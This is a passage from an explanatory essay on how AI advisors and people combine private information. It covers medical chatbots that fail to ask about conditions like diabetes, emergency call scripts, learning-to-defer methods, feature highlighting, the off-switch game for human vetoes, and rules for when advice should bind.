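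With no special instructions, the models gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered a single question in 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model. Many of these replies also contained questions, but a patient who finds the advice reassuring may never get that far. The exception was the case that opened with "chest hurt", where all three models began with emergency warnings and questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three asked in their first reply about long-term illness or medication. (The consumer version of ChatGPT, which the researchers tried separately, did ask about major medical conditions. It did so near the end of a long message, after advice about sips of water and bland food.)

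The researchers then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician. Instances of advice given before the user had answered any questions fell from 9 of 12 to none. The models could evidently ask first but didn't by default, perhaps because most medical tests of AI include a complete case and give no credit for asking questions.

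But models that asked questions first did not always ask about the right thing. In a second set of conversations, another language model played the patient and revealed medical facts only in response to questions. The patient revealed the long ride in all six conversations about the calf, but revealed the diabetes in only one of the six about vomiting, and the model in that conversation had not been given the instruction. Once the patient mentioned skipping insulin, every model recognized the danger.

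The instruction may be part of the reason. According to the published summary, the model should ask about age, danger signs, and the location, severity, timing and course of the symptoms. The summary does not mention existing illness or medication. If the full wording also omits them, the instruction has the same problem as the ambulance script.

The study used four cases and one conversation for each combination, so it can show that the problem exists in current models but not how common it is. It had no human doctors for comparison and no harmless cases to show whether the extra questions would waste people's time. Its patient was also simulated, a particular concern given the Oxford result. A real person might mention diabetes without being asked, or might not mention it even when asked about "major medical conditions", because they think of it as just a sugar problem.

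Doctors have long relied on questions to get the facts they need from patients. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Hampton and others in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), the American Academy of Family Physicians argues that chatbots need to become much better at asking for information that patients may not realize is relevant, though each extra question also takes up the patient's time.

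### When both sides miss the same fact

The chest-pain case suggests that models ask more carefully when a message sounds alarming. People probably also volunteer more facts when they are alarmed. If so, the model's questions and the person's own disclosures tend to fall short in the same conversations, those where nothing seems alarming. Together they are then a weaker safeguard than their separate averages would suggest.

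In an invented example, half of all conversations open with something alarming. In these, the user volunteers the decisive fact 80 per cent of the time, and the chatbot would ask for it 90 per cent of the time. In the other half, which open with something that sounds harmless, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Overall, the user volunteers the fact in half of conversations, and the chatbot would ask for it in half. If these two safeguards failed independently, both would fail in 25 per cent of conversations (0.5 × 0.5). But both fail in 2 per cent of the alarming conversations (0.2 × 0.1) and 72 per cent of the harmless-sounding ones (0.8 × 0.9). The fact therefore goes missing in 37 per cent of all conversations, and nearly all of these are conversations that sounded harmless at the start.

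This also makes it hard to judge from the answer alone whether a chatbot is safe. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are vomiting and blame something they ate, and that ten of them have diabetes and have skipped their insulin. Advice to rest, sip water and wait suits most of the others but could be fatal for these ten. A reviewer who reads 50 of the conversations at random has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten. Even if the sample includes one, the conversation looks like the others unless the diabetes came up. The reviewer would rate the advice as sensible because it is the best recommendation given what the chatbot was told.

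The reviewer, like an auditor of the hospital router, would need a record of the missing fact. Researchers who write the cases themselves have one, so Hua and colleagues could see that the advice in the vomiting case was premature. A company reviewing its ordinary chat logs usually has no such record. It could ask users later what happened to them, but this would take effort and raise privacy questions.

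General warnings help somewhat. The ChatGPT reply about vomiting told people with "significant underlying medical conditions", a category that includes diabetes, to seek urgent care. A warning like this can help a user with diabetes even if the chatbot is never told about the condition. But the user has to notice the warning and recognize that it applies to them, which requires some of the medical knowledge they came to the chatbot for.

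### What emergency calls do differently

Someone who calls an ambulance is in a similar position to a chatbot user. The caller can see the patient, knows what has happened and may know the medical history. The operator knows the protocol and the health service, and may have access to records. Neither can decide well alone. The caller is also often frightened and new to the situation, while the operator deals with such calls every day.

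In a call, however, the operator leads by asking questions in a set order, so the caller doesn't have to work out which facts are relevant. With a chatbot, the user chooses the subject, decides how much to say and can leave as soon as an answer looks good enough. A scripted call reliably collects answers to the scripted questions but can miss a decisive fact outside them, as happened with Addison's disease. A user can tell a chatbot such a fact at any point, but the chatbot may not ask for even the basic ones.

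Making the chatbot lead the conversation combines the two arrangements. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) tried this in early 2024 by having an early version of ChatGPT play an American 9-1-1 call taker. They told it to ask one question at a time and always follow up. Twenty-five people without first aid training each entered a room where a mannequin was bleeding heavily from the shoulder, with only ChatGPT's spoken guidance to help them.

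ChatGPT led the conversation, giving a command in 74 per cent of its turns and asking a question in 62 per cent, while participants asked questions in only 11 per cent of theirs. But only five of the 25 participants controlled the bleeding. The other 20 failed to use padding, to press firmly enough or to keep up the pressure. The instructions can't easily explain who succeeded, because both groups received mostly the same ones. ChatGPT told nearly everyone to press on the wound, but told only 72 per cent to keep pressing.

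ChatGPT could not see the participants' hands. Participants could see how they were pressing, but they did not know how firmly they needed to press, so they had no reason to describe their technique. In one conversation, ChatGPT asked whether the bleeding was slowing, and the participant said no. ChatGPT told her to keep pressing firmly and asked whether she could raise the shoulder. A person who could see her would have noticed at once if she was pressing too lightly. An experienced operator who could not see her might have asked whether she was using both hands and her full weight.

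The same conversation shows how a badly framed question can lose information. At the start, ChatGPT asked whether the victim was "conscious and breathing", and the participant answered no. That could mean the victim had fainted or had stopped breathing, and the second would call for resuscitation. ChatGPT moved on to the wound without asking which it was. It later ended the call with the bleeding still uncontrolled.

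Participants had little sense of how well they had done. Those who controlled the bleeding rated their trust in ChatGPT at 18 out of 25 on average, and those who didn't rated it at 18.6. The model is now several generations old, so its success rate is out of date. But current models would have the same difficulty if the caller's voice were their only input, and adding a camera would help with this particular fact more than improving the model would.

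### Teams in which each member knows something different

Psychologists have studied a related failure in groups of people. Suppose three managers are choosing between two suppliers. All three know the same three advantages of supplier A. Supplier B has six advantages, but each manager knows only two of them, and no two managers know the same ones. Each manager counts three advantages for A and two for B, so each prefers A. If they pooled what they know, they would count three for A and six for B. Researchers call this a hidden profile, and groups often fail to find the better option.

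*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes an established model in which three habits cause the problem. Teams negotiate over the preferences members had before the meeting instead of exchanging facts. They spend more time on facts that everybody already knows. Individual members also give more weight to information that someone else can confirm, which puts a fact known to only one person at a disadvantage.

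Zercher and colleagues tested whether an AI team member could help people solve a hidden profile. They had 215 people work in 81 teams. Some teams had only human members, while others also had an assistant based on ChatGPT that knew either all the relevant facts or, like each human member, only some of them. Only the teams with the fully informed AI made more accurate decisions than the purely human teams.

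In the University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026), the fully informed AI helped by consistently recommending the option that the human members had rejected most strongly, which led them to consider facts they had passed over. They trusted it when they could check what it told them against their own knowledge. Teams with a partly informed AI couldn't fully check what it told them. They discussed its contributions but often rejected them and went with the majority's preference, even when that was wrong.

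Some of this distrust was reasonable, since language models do sometimes invent facts. But it is a problem for any advisor with private information, because the facts that only the advisor has are its most valuable contribution, and nobody else can confirm them. The fully informed AI may have avoided this problem because it could also mention things each member already knew, and so earn some trust before telling them anything new.

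The experiment was exploratory, and the task favoured an AI that disagreed with the group, because in a hidden profile the option most people prefer at first is wrong by design. In ordinary meetings, an AI that regularly argued against the majority would often argue for the worse choice.

A person talking alone with a chatbot may fall into the same habits as these teams. A user who starts by suggesting food poisoning gets a reply about food poisoning, and the two then discuss what they both already know. The reply can feel like confirmation, although the chatbot got the idea from the user. The fully informed AI did not have this problem because the researchers had given it every member's facts before the meeting. In an ordinary meeting, the members would have to tell it those facts themselves, and they might leave out the same ones they fail to tell each other.

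## How can the person's knowledge be brought in, and who should have the last word?

People often leave out a decisive fact because nobody asks about it, so the most direct remedy is for the advisor to ask. In the two-hospital example, a reliable answer about the heart attack was worth 0.025 per ill passenger. If each minute of delay reduces that benefit by 0.005, the advisor should ask as long as it takes less than five minutes.

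The router can gain more by asking only about some passengers. Suppose half of all ill passengers are over 60, and 15 per cent of these are having a heart attack, compared with 5 per cent of the younger ones. Without an answer, the router would send both groups to A. An answer is worth 0.0375 for an older passenger (0.15 × 0.25) and 0.0125 for a younger one. If asking takes four minutes and the delay subtracts 0.02, asking about everyone gains an average of 0.005 per passenger. Asking only about the older ones gains 0.0175 per older passenger, or nearly 0.009 when averaged over all ill passengers.

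Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove that a rule of this kind makes the best use of a limited number of questions. For a case with recorded data $x$, the system should ask when

$$E[\text{loss without the answer}\mid x]-E[\text{loss with the answer}\mid x]>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest threshold that keeps the number of questions within the budget. Their example is an emergency department, where physicians already have a high workload and frequent interruptions. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) has the same condition with a fee for each question in place of a budget. It also notes that a system generally doesn't find out how an expert it did not consult would have done. A router that stopped asking about younger passengers would therefore stop collecting the evidence that could show this to be a mistake.

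How much delay a question causes also depends on when it is asked. NHS Pathways asks about adrenal insufficiency in unconscious patients once the ambulance is on its way, when the question no longer delays it. Asking a conscious caller with a broken hip at the same point would cause very little delay.

A specific question can only bring in a fact that the designers foresaw. An open one, such as "Do you know anything about this passenger that isn't in the flight data?", could bring in others, but the captain has to recognize what is relevant, and the router needs some way to use an answer in ordinary words. Pugnana and colleagues allow for such answers by using a second model to combine the recorded data with whatever the expert supplies, which can be a prediction, a test result or a whole medical report. When the expert supplied richer information than a prediction, this worked better in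 their experiments than handing the entire decision to the expert. But the system still uses only the recorded data to decide whether to ask, so it can't tell when a particular captain has something unusual to report.

### Staying silent when advice won't help

An advisor can also ask for the person's own estimate first and give advice only if it is likely to improve on that estimate. Noti and Chen (2022) tried this approach in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, motivated by data from an earlier experiment in which people estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36 per cent of cases the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's worse.

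They then trained a policy to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person, and tested it on 1,096 online participants, who each assessed 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants received advice | Average score | Share of advice they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
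| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the trained policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The trained policy gave advice in only 37 per cent of cases, and its participants did slightly better overall than those who always received advice. (No real system could achieve the result in the last row, because it depends on knowing the outcome in advance.) They wrongly rated 23 per cent of harmless defendants as risky, compared with 38 per cent for people who always saw the advice, but they missed 51 per cent of those who broke the terms, compared with 42 per cent. A court that cared more about missing these defendants might prefer constant advice.

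The participants had little information that the algorithm lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how well the policy would work for someone who knows a decisive private fact. Someone who knows that the professor has broken his leg would put his chance of going to the cinema near zero, while the table gives 90 per cent. A policy trained on ordinary Fridays would probably classify her more accurate estimate as a large error and send her the advice. The policy could also make the opposite mistake and withhold needed advice from an operator because her guess was confident.

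### Reminding people what the advisor lacks

Reminding people what the model lacks takes less time than asking them a question, and leaves them to make the adjustment. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* tested this with 664 people, who predicted the prices of 24 houses with help from a model. Everyone saw eight facts about each house, but the researchers withheld three of them from the model, including the number of bathrooms and a rating of materials and finish. This lowered the model's accuracy from 81 to 70 per cent. One group received no reminder, another was told at the start which three facts the model lacked, and a third was told at the start and again with every house. All participants learned the true prices of the first 12 houses, and the main analysis covers the other 12.

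Repeated reminders made people's predictions easier to explain as a combination of the model's figure and the three missing facts, and the unexplained variation fell by almost half. The change came from people with a lot of experience browsing homes, who tended to set the model aside without the reminders. One of them described starting from the model's price, assuming it reflected average values for the missing facts, and adjusting up or down. This is very close to what the café manager should have done.

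But the reminders did not significantly improve accuracy. On average, participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by $17,466 without reminders, $15,560 with the single reminder and $20,226 with repeated ones. Among less experienced participants, the single reminder increased errors. The paper suggests that knowing about the gap led them to make adjustments but did not help them adjust well.

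These results are less encouraging than those of the forecasting experiment in which showing people an algorithm's inputs cut their errors by a quarter. This may be because participants hardly needed the reminders. The missing facts were on the screen in a list of only eight, and all three groups had learned from feedback on the first 12 houses that two of the facts mattered. Reminders may be more useful when a fact is out of view, as the traffic was at Hanover. The pilots there had received a general reminder before they started, and several still overlooked the traffic. A prompt that named traffic at the moment of choice might have worked better, but a designer who thought of traffic could also give the aid traffic data.

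### Showing what the advisor adds

Explanations can also help when the advisor knows something the operator does not, by showing her which part of the advice is new to her. A common method, SHAP, divides a prediction into amounts contributed by each input. When predicting a house's price, for example, it might attribute minus $13,300 to the lack of a fireplace. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that highlights the inputs through which the AI adds information missing from people's own estimates. To find these inputs, Guo, Wu and colleagues first had to collect estimates from other people on the same task.

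In their experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised the estimates with an AI's help. The researchers relabelled two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so participants could barely interpret them but the AI could still use them. The average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, by 5.88 with the standard explanation and by 6.94 when the new highlights were added to that explanation.

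That is a gain of about one percentage point, in an experiment designed to give the AI something to add. A second AI was about as accurate but lacked the two disguised facts. With the highlights, it reduced people's error by 5.31 points, less than its average of 5.96 across all three displays. Highlights may therefore do harm when the advisor has little to add, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

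This kind of explanation might reduce double counting. If the radiologists who counted the evidence from the same X-ray twice had known which part of the AI's prediction went beyond their own reading, they could have adjusted only for that part. It would help less with a captain who knows something the automated advisor does not, and Guo and colleagues leave such settings to future work.

Their method can also measure what people add to an AI. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, radiologists' written reports contained useful information missing from the predictions of all five AI models tested, and each model's predictions contained useful information missing from the reports. A hospital could use this measurement to decide whether its doctors' notes are worth feeding into a system before paying to do so.

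### Pointing to facts instead of recommending

An advisor could point to the few facts that matter most in the case instead of making a recommendation, so that the operator can combine them with what she knows. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* tries this in a simulation with 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated buyer starts by assuming typical values for a home's price and 43 other characteristics, and revises them when the algorithm reveals some of those characteristics. Losses are scaled so that showing the buyer nothing gives a loss of 1.

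| What the algorithm shows | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| The same ten facts for every home | 0.39 |
| Ten facts chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 facts | 0.24 |
| As many facts as help for each home, typically 25 | 0.13 |

Ten well-chosen facts worked better than all 43, because some of the others moved the buyer's estimate of the price in the wrong direction. However, the algorithm already had the home's actual price and could choose facts that pointed towards it, whereas an advisor in an emergency doesn't know the outcome in advance. The simulation also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would use the chosen facts as the simulated buyer did.

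A display designed for someone with no private information is guaranteed to be the safest choice only if the person viewing it is "sophisticated". The guarantee fails for a "naive" person, who takes each displayed fact at face value and ignores why the algorithm chose it.

A captain may miss what a display implies by leaving a reading out. Suppose the aircraft carries a heart monitor whose trace shows for certain whether a passenger is having a heart attack, but the captain's screen can show only one reading. It shows the trace if it is abnormal and the passenger's temperature otherwise. A sophisticated captain who sees a temperature infers that the trace was normal. A naive captain doesn't make this inference, so she still believes that the chance of a heart attack is one in ten. She goes to A, which happens to be the right choice.

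Private information can make the naive captain's decisions worse. Suppose she can observe a sign that appears in 90 per cent of heart attacks and 10 per cent of other illnesses. When a passenger shows the sign, she raises her estimate of a heart attack from 10 to 50 per cent and diverts to B. But the screen shows a temperature only for passengers who aren't having a heart attack, so these diversions are all needless, and they lower the average chance of a good outcome by 0.0045 (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05). She applies Bayes' rule to the sign correctly, but she starts from 10 per cent when the displayed temperature has already ruled out a heart attack.

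Printing "trace normal" next to the temperature would solve the problem here. More generally, the paper recommends designing for people who take facts at face value. The best display for an ideal reasoner can be a code, in which the choice of which fact to show reveals the value of a hidden one. Finding that display can be computationally intractable, even if it shows only one fact. In one of the paper's examples, a sophisticated person can infer everything from such a code, but a naive person does far worse with it than with a simple display.

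### Advice for people who follow it only sometimes

All these designs leave the operator free to depart from the advice, and advice that is best for someone who always follows it can harm someone who follows it only most of the time. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives a two-step example. In a medical version, a doctor's usual treatment scores 0.50. The algorithm recommends a new treatment that scores 0.55 if the doctor also follows its advice at the second step. But she has little experience with the new treatment, and if she returns to her habits at the second step, the patient does badly.

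If she follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$, the average score with one choice of the example's settings is

$$0.50+\theta(\theta-0.95)$$

A doctor who follows half of the recommendations scores 0.275, and one who follows 90 per cent of them scores 0.455, but both would do better with their usual treatment. The advice helps only doctors who follow it more than 95 per cent of the time. For everyone else, the best recommendation is the usual treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of compliance short of perfect, there are problems in which advice that ignores imperfect compliance makes results worse than the usual treatment by an arbitrarily large amount. In other versions of the example, a mixture of the advice and the usual treatment works better than either alone.

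Their remedy is to estimate how often people will follow the advice and then choose the recommendations that give the best results at that rate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study by Sun and colleagues of a simpler adjustment in Alibaba's warehouses. An algorithm there recommended box sizes without considering that some items fold or compress, and packers could see when a smaller box would do. Changing the recommendations that packers were likely to overrule reduced departures from the advice by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent.

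The general model leaves out why people depart from the advice. It represents a doctor who notices that this patient couldn't tolerate the new treatment in the same way as a doctor who simply prefers the old one. Planning for departures therefore limits the damage from bad ones but doesn't use the knowledge behind good ones. The warehouse is a better example in this respect, because the overrides there revealed a missing input that a designer could identify.

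### Handing over some of the cases

The system could instead decide some cases itself and leave others to the person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call their method for doing this learning to defer. The system sees recorded data $X$, while the person sees $X$ and some additional information $Z$. For each past case $i$, let $f(X_i)$ be the system's prediction, $h(X_i,Z_i)$ the person's prediction and $Y_i$ the true answer, and let $\ell$ measure the loss from a wrong prediction. The variable $s_i$ is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the $f$ and $g$ that minimize

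$$\sum_i\Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell\big(Y_i,f(X_i)\big)+s_i\,\ell\big(Y_i,h(X_i,Z_i)\big)\Big],\qquad s_i=g(X_i)$$

An older method, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty for every case the system hands to a person, so the system hands over the cases it is uncertain about, even if the person would do worse. Madras and colleagues give the example of a system that is poor at recognizing a type of melanoma without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the system should keep those cases. It should hand over the cases in which the doctor does better, even when it is fairly confident. In simulations with artificial decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, Madras and colleagues' method improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined decisions.

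The limitation is that the hand-over rule $g$ depends on $X$ alone, so it treats all cases with the same recorded data alike. Suppose a hundred cases share the same data, and the system would get 75 of them right. In ten of the other 25, the person knows a decisive fact and would be right. She would also be right in 60 of the remaining 90, making 70 in all. Since 75 is more than 70, the trained rule assigns all hundred cases to the system. Giving the person only the ten cases in which she knows the decisive fact would produce 85 correct decisions, but the rule can't pick those out. Training can identify the kinds of case in which people tend to have information the system lacks, but the rule can't detect when a particular person has it in a particular case.

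Sometimes no choice of decision-maker is good enough. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four possible answers. The machine's fact narrows them to two, and the expert's fact narrows them to a different two, so each alone is right half the time. No rule that uses the machine's fact to decide when to hand over to the expert can do better than 50 per cent. Even always picking whichever party happened to be right would reach only 75 per cent if the two guess independently. A model given both facts is right every time, which is a strong argument for adding the expert's fact to the model rather than only involving the expert in the decision.

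A newer method, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), also chooses which extra information to send to the expert along with the case. The same source may correct one expert's mistakes and add little for another, so the method compares the loss for each pairing of expert and source. This could get a runway report to a captain who needs it. But the method still chooses from the original input, before it receives the extra information, so it is no better at detecting the captain's private fact.

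### The case for a human veto

The person is often the only one who can tell that she has relevant information, which is a reason to let her decide when to step in. The off-switch game, a model from AI safety research, makes this argument precise. A machine can take an action worth $U$ to the person, where doing nothing is worth zero. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to allow or stop the action. If the person knows $U$ and stops the action only when it would do harm, waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. This is at least as much as the value of acting at once, $E[U]$, or of switching off, zero, for the same reason that free information can't hurt in Good's proof.

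People who make mistakes can also be useful as a check, but only up to a point. Suppose the action is right with probability $p$ and then gains $G$, and otherwise loses $L$. The person makes the wrong call in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Comparing the expected results shows that her veto helps if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{(1-p)L}{pG+(1-p)L}$$

When gains and losses are the same size, this reduces to $\varepsilon<1-p$, so she must be wrong less often than the machine. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, she must be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. But if the harm from a bad action is 20 times the benefit of a good one, the limit rises to about 51 per cent. Even a poor judge is then worth having, because stopping a good action does much less harm than allowing a bad one.

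The argument is more complicated when the machine also has private information. Suppose a pump is about to give a drug, and its software has a blood result that the nurse hasn't seen, while the nurse can see how the patient looks. The four combinations of blood result and appearance in the table are equally common, and the figures give the benefit of the dose compared with no dose.

| | Patient looks well | Patient looks unwell |
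|---|---|---|
| Good blood result | +10 | +4 |
| Bad blood result | +4 | −10 |

If the pump always waits for the nurse, she allows the dose for patients who look well, which is worth 7 on average, and stops it for the others, for whom it would be worth −3. The overall average is 3.5. If the pump gives the dose without waiting when the blood result is good, and waits otherwise, the average rises to 4.5 because some patients get a helpful dose that the nurse would have stopped. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that such cases arise even when the person is perfectly rational.

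In this example, a simple way to keep the nurse in charge is for the pump to show her the blood result and always wait. The average is then also 4.5. According to the paper, more information or communication never lowers the result that the two can achieve together, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often when both behave optimally. So a designer whose priority is to keep people in control can't assume that better communication will always do that.

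Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system safely. Under the article, they should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output. High-risk uses include classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of products already regulated for safety.

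Article 14 gives overseers the power to act on private information, but that power is of little use to an overseer who doesn't realize the system lacks a fact. A veto can also be too blunt. For the King Air crew, a way to tell Autoland they were conscious would have been more useful than the power to switch it off.

### When advice should bind

Collision avoidance is the clearest case for taking the override away. International procedures require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even against a controller's orders, as the Überlingen investigators wanted. The two crews have to coordinate, and neither they nor the controller can check the system's information about the other aircraft in time. Doing nothing, the safe option in the off-switch game, is not safe here, because an aircraft that ignores the advisory keeps flying towards the other one. Even so, pilots may disregard an advisory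 if following it would endanger the aircraft.

Outside aviation, the usual argument for binding advice is that people override too much. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a system's recommendations 71 per cent of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. People can also waste advice without rejecting it. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed data on more than 5,000 people who tried to recognize faked videos. The AI's predictions held about 65 per cent of the available information value, compared with about 15 per cent for people's own judgments. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments still held only about 30 per cent, so they failed to use most of what the AI could have contributed.

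But the retailer's average combines opposite effects, because overrides raised profits on products whose sales were growing and lowered them on products in decline. One explanation is that the system had little sales history for newer products, so the merchants' knowledge added more. Making the advice binding for old products and optional for new ones would probably have worked better than applying either policy to every product. Learning to defer could produce such a rule, because the data include each product's age.

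The same reasoning favours a veto where the system has few past cases to draw on, where a bad action does much more harm than a delay, and where the operator has time to check what she thinks she knows. It favours binding advice where a record of overrides shows that most were wrong, or where other people's safety depends on the operator following the system's advice. That record needs careful reading where people learn outcomes only after they choose to act. In such settings, even a rational person may never find out how accurate a machine is and may overrule it indefinitely, according to a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarize. People's distrust of a system is then weak evidence about its quality.

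### Overrides that require a stated fact

Designers can also let the operator override the advice only if she states the fact behind her decision. If the advisor can use that fact, it can recalculate. For example, if a captain enters "heart attack", the router would change its recommendation to B, and the captain would no longer need to override it. If the advisor cannot use the fact, as with Addison's disease in the call script, the override stands and the fact is recorded.

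Requiring the expert to name a checkable fact before overriding the formula could remove many false exceptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, she overrode the formula in ten real broken-leg cases and 50 imagined ones, and made 20 fewer correct predictions than the formula alone. Suppose the requirement stops 45 of the imagined overrides and, because some real facts are hard to put into words, one of the real ones. The nine remaining real overrides correct nine errors, while the five imagined ones correct one error and introduce four. The expert now makes six more correct predictions than the formula, although she knows no more than before. These rates are invented, and the benefit depends on whether the requirement stops more false exceptions than true ones.

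If operators must give a reason before overriding the advisor, those in a hurry may type anything the form accepts or select "other". A stated fact can also be true but make no difference to the decision, and only a recalculation would show this. In an emergency, typing a reason could delay the patient's care, so the operator should be able to act first and give the reason afterwards.

The recorded reasons would be useful even if they didn't change the decision at the time. They could be used for Meehl's check on claimed broken legs. If a reason recurs and usually proves correct, such as foldable items in a warehouse, the designers can see which input to add.

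The requirement works least well for impressions. A doctor who thinks a patient looks grey may be right to worry even if she can't name a diagnosis, and a form that accepts only hard facts would give her no way to report this. The form could let her rate how ill the patient looks, and the formula could weight such ratings by how well they have predicted outcomes. She would still need a veto for the rare patient whose condition those past ratings don't cover.
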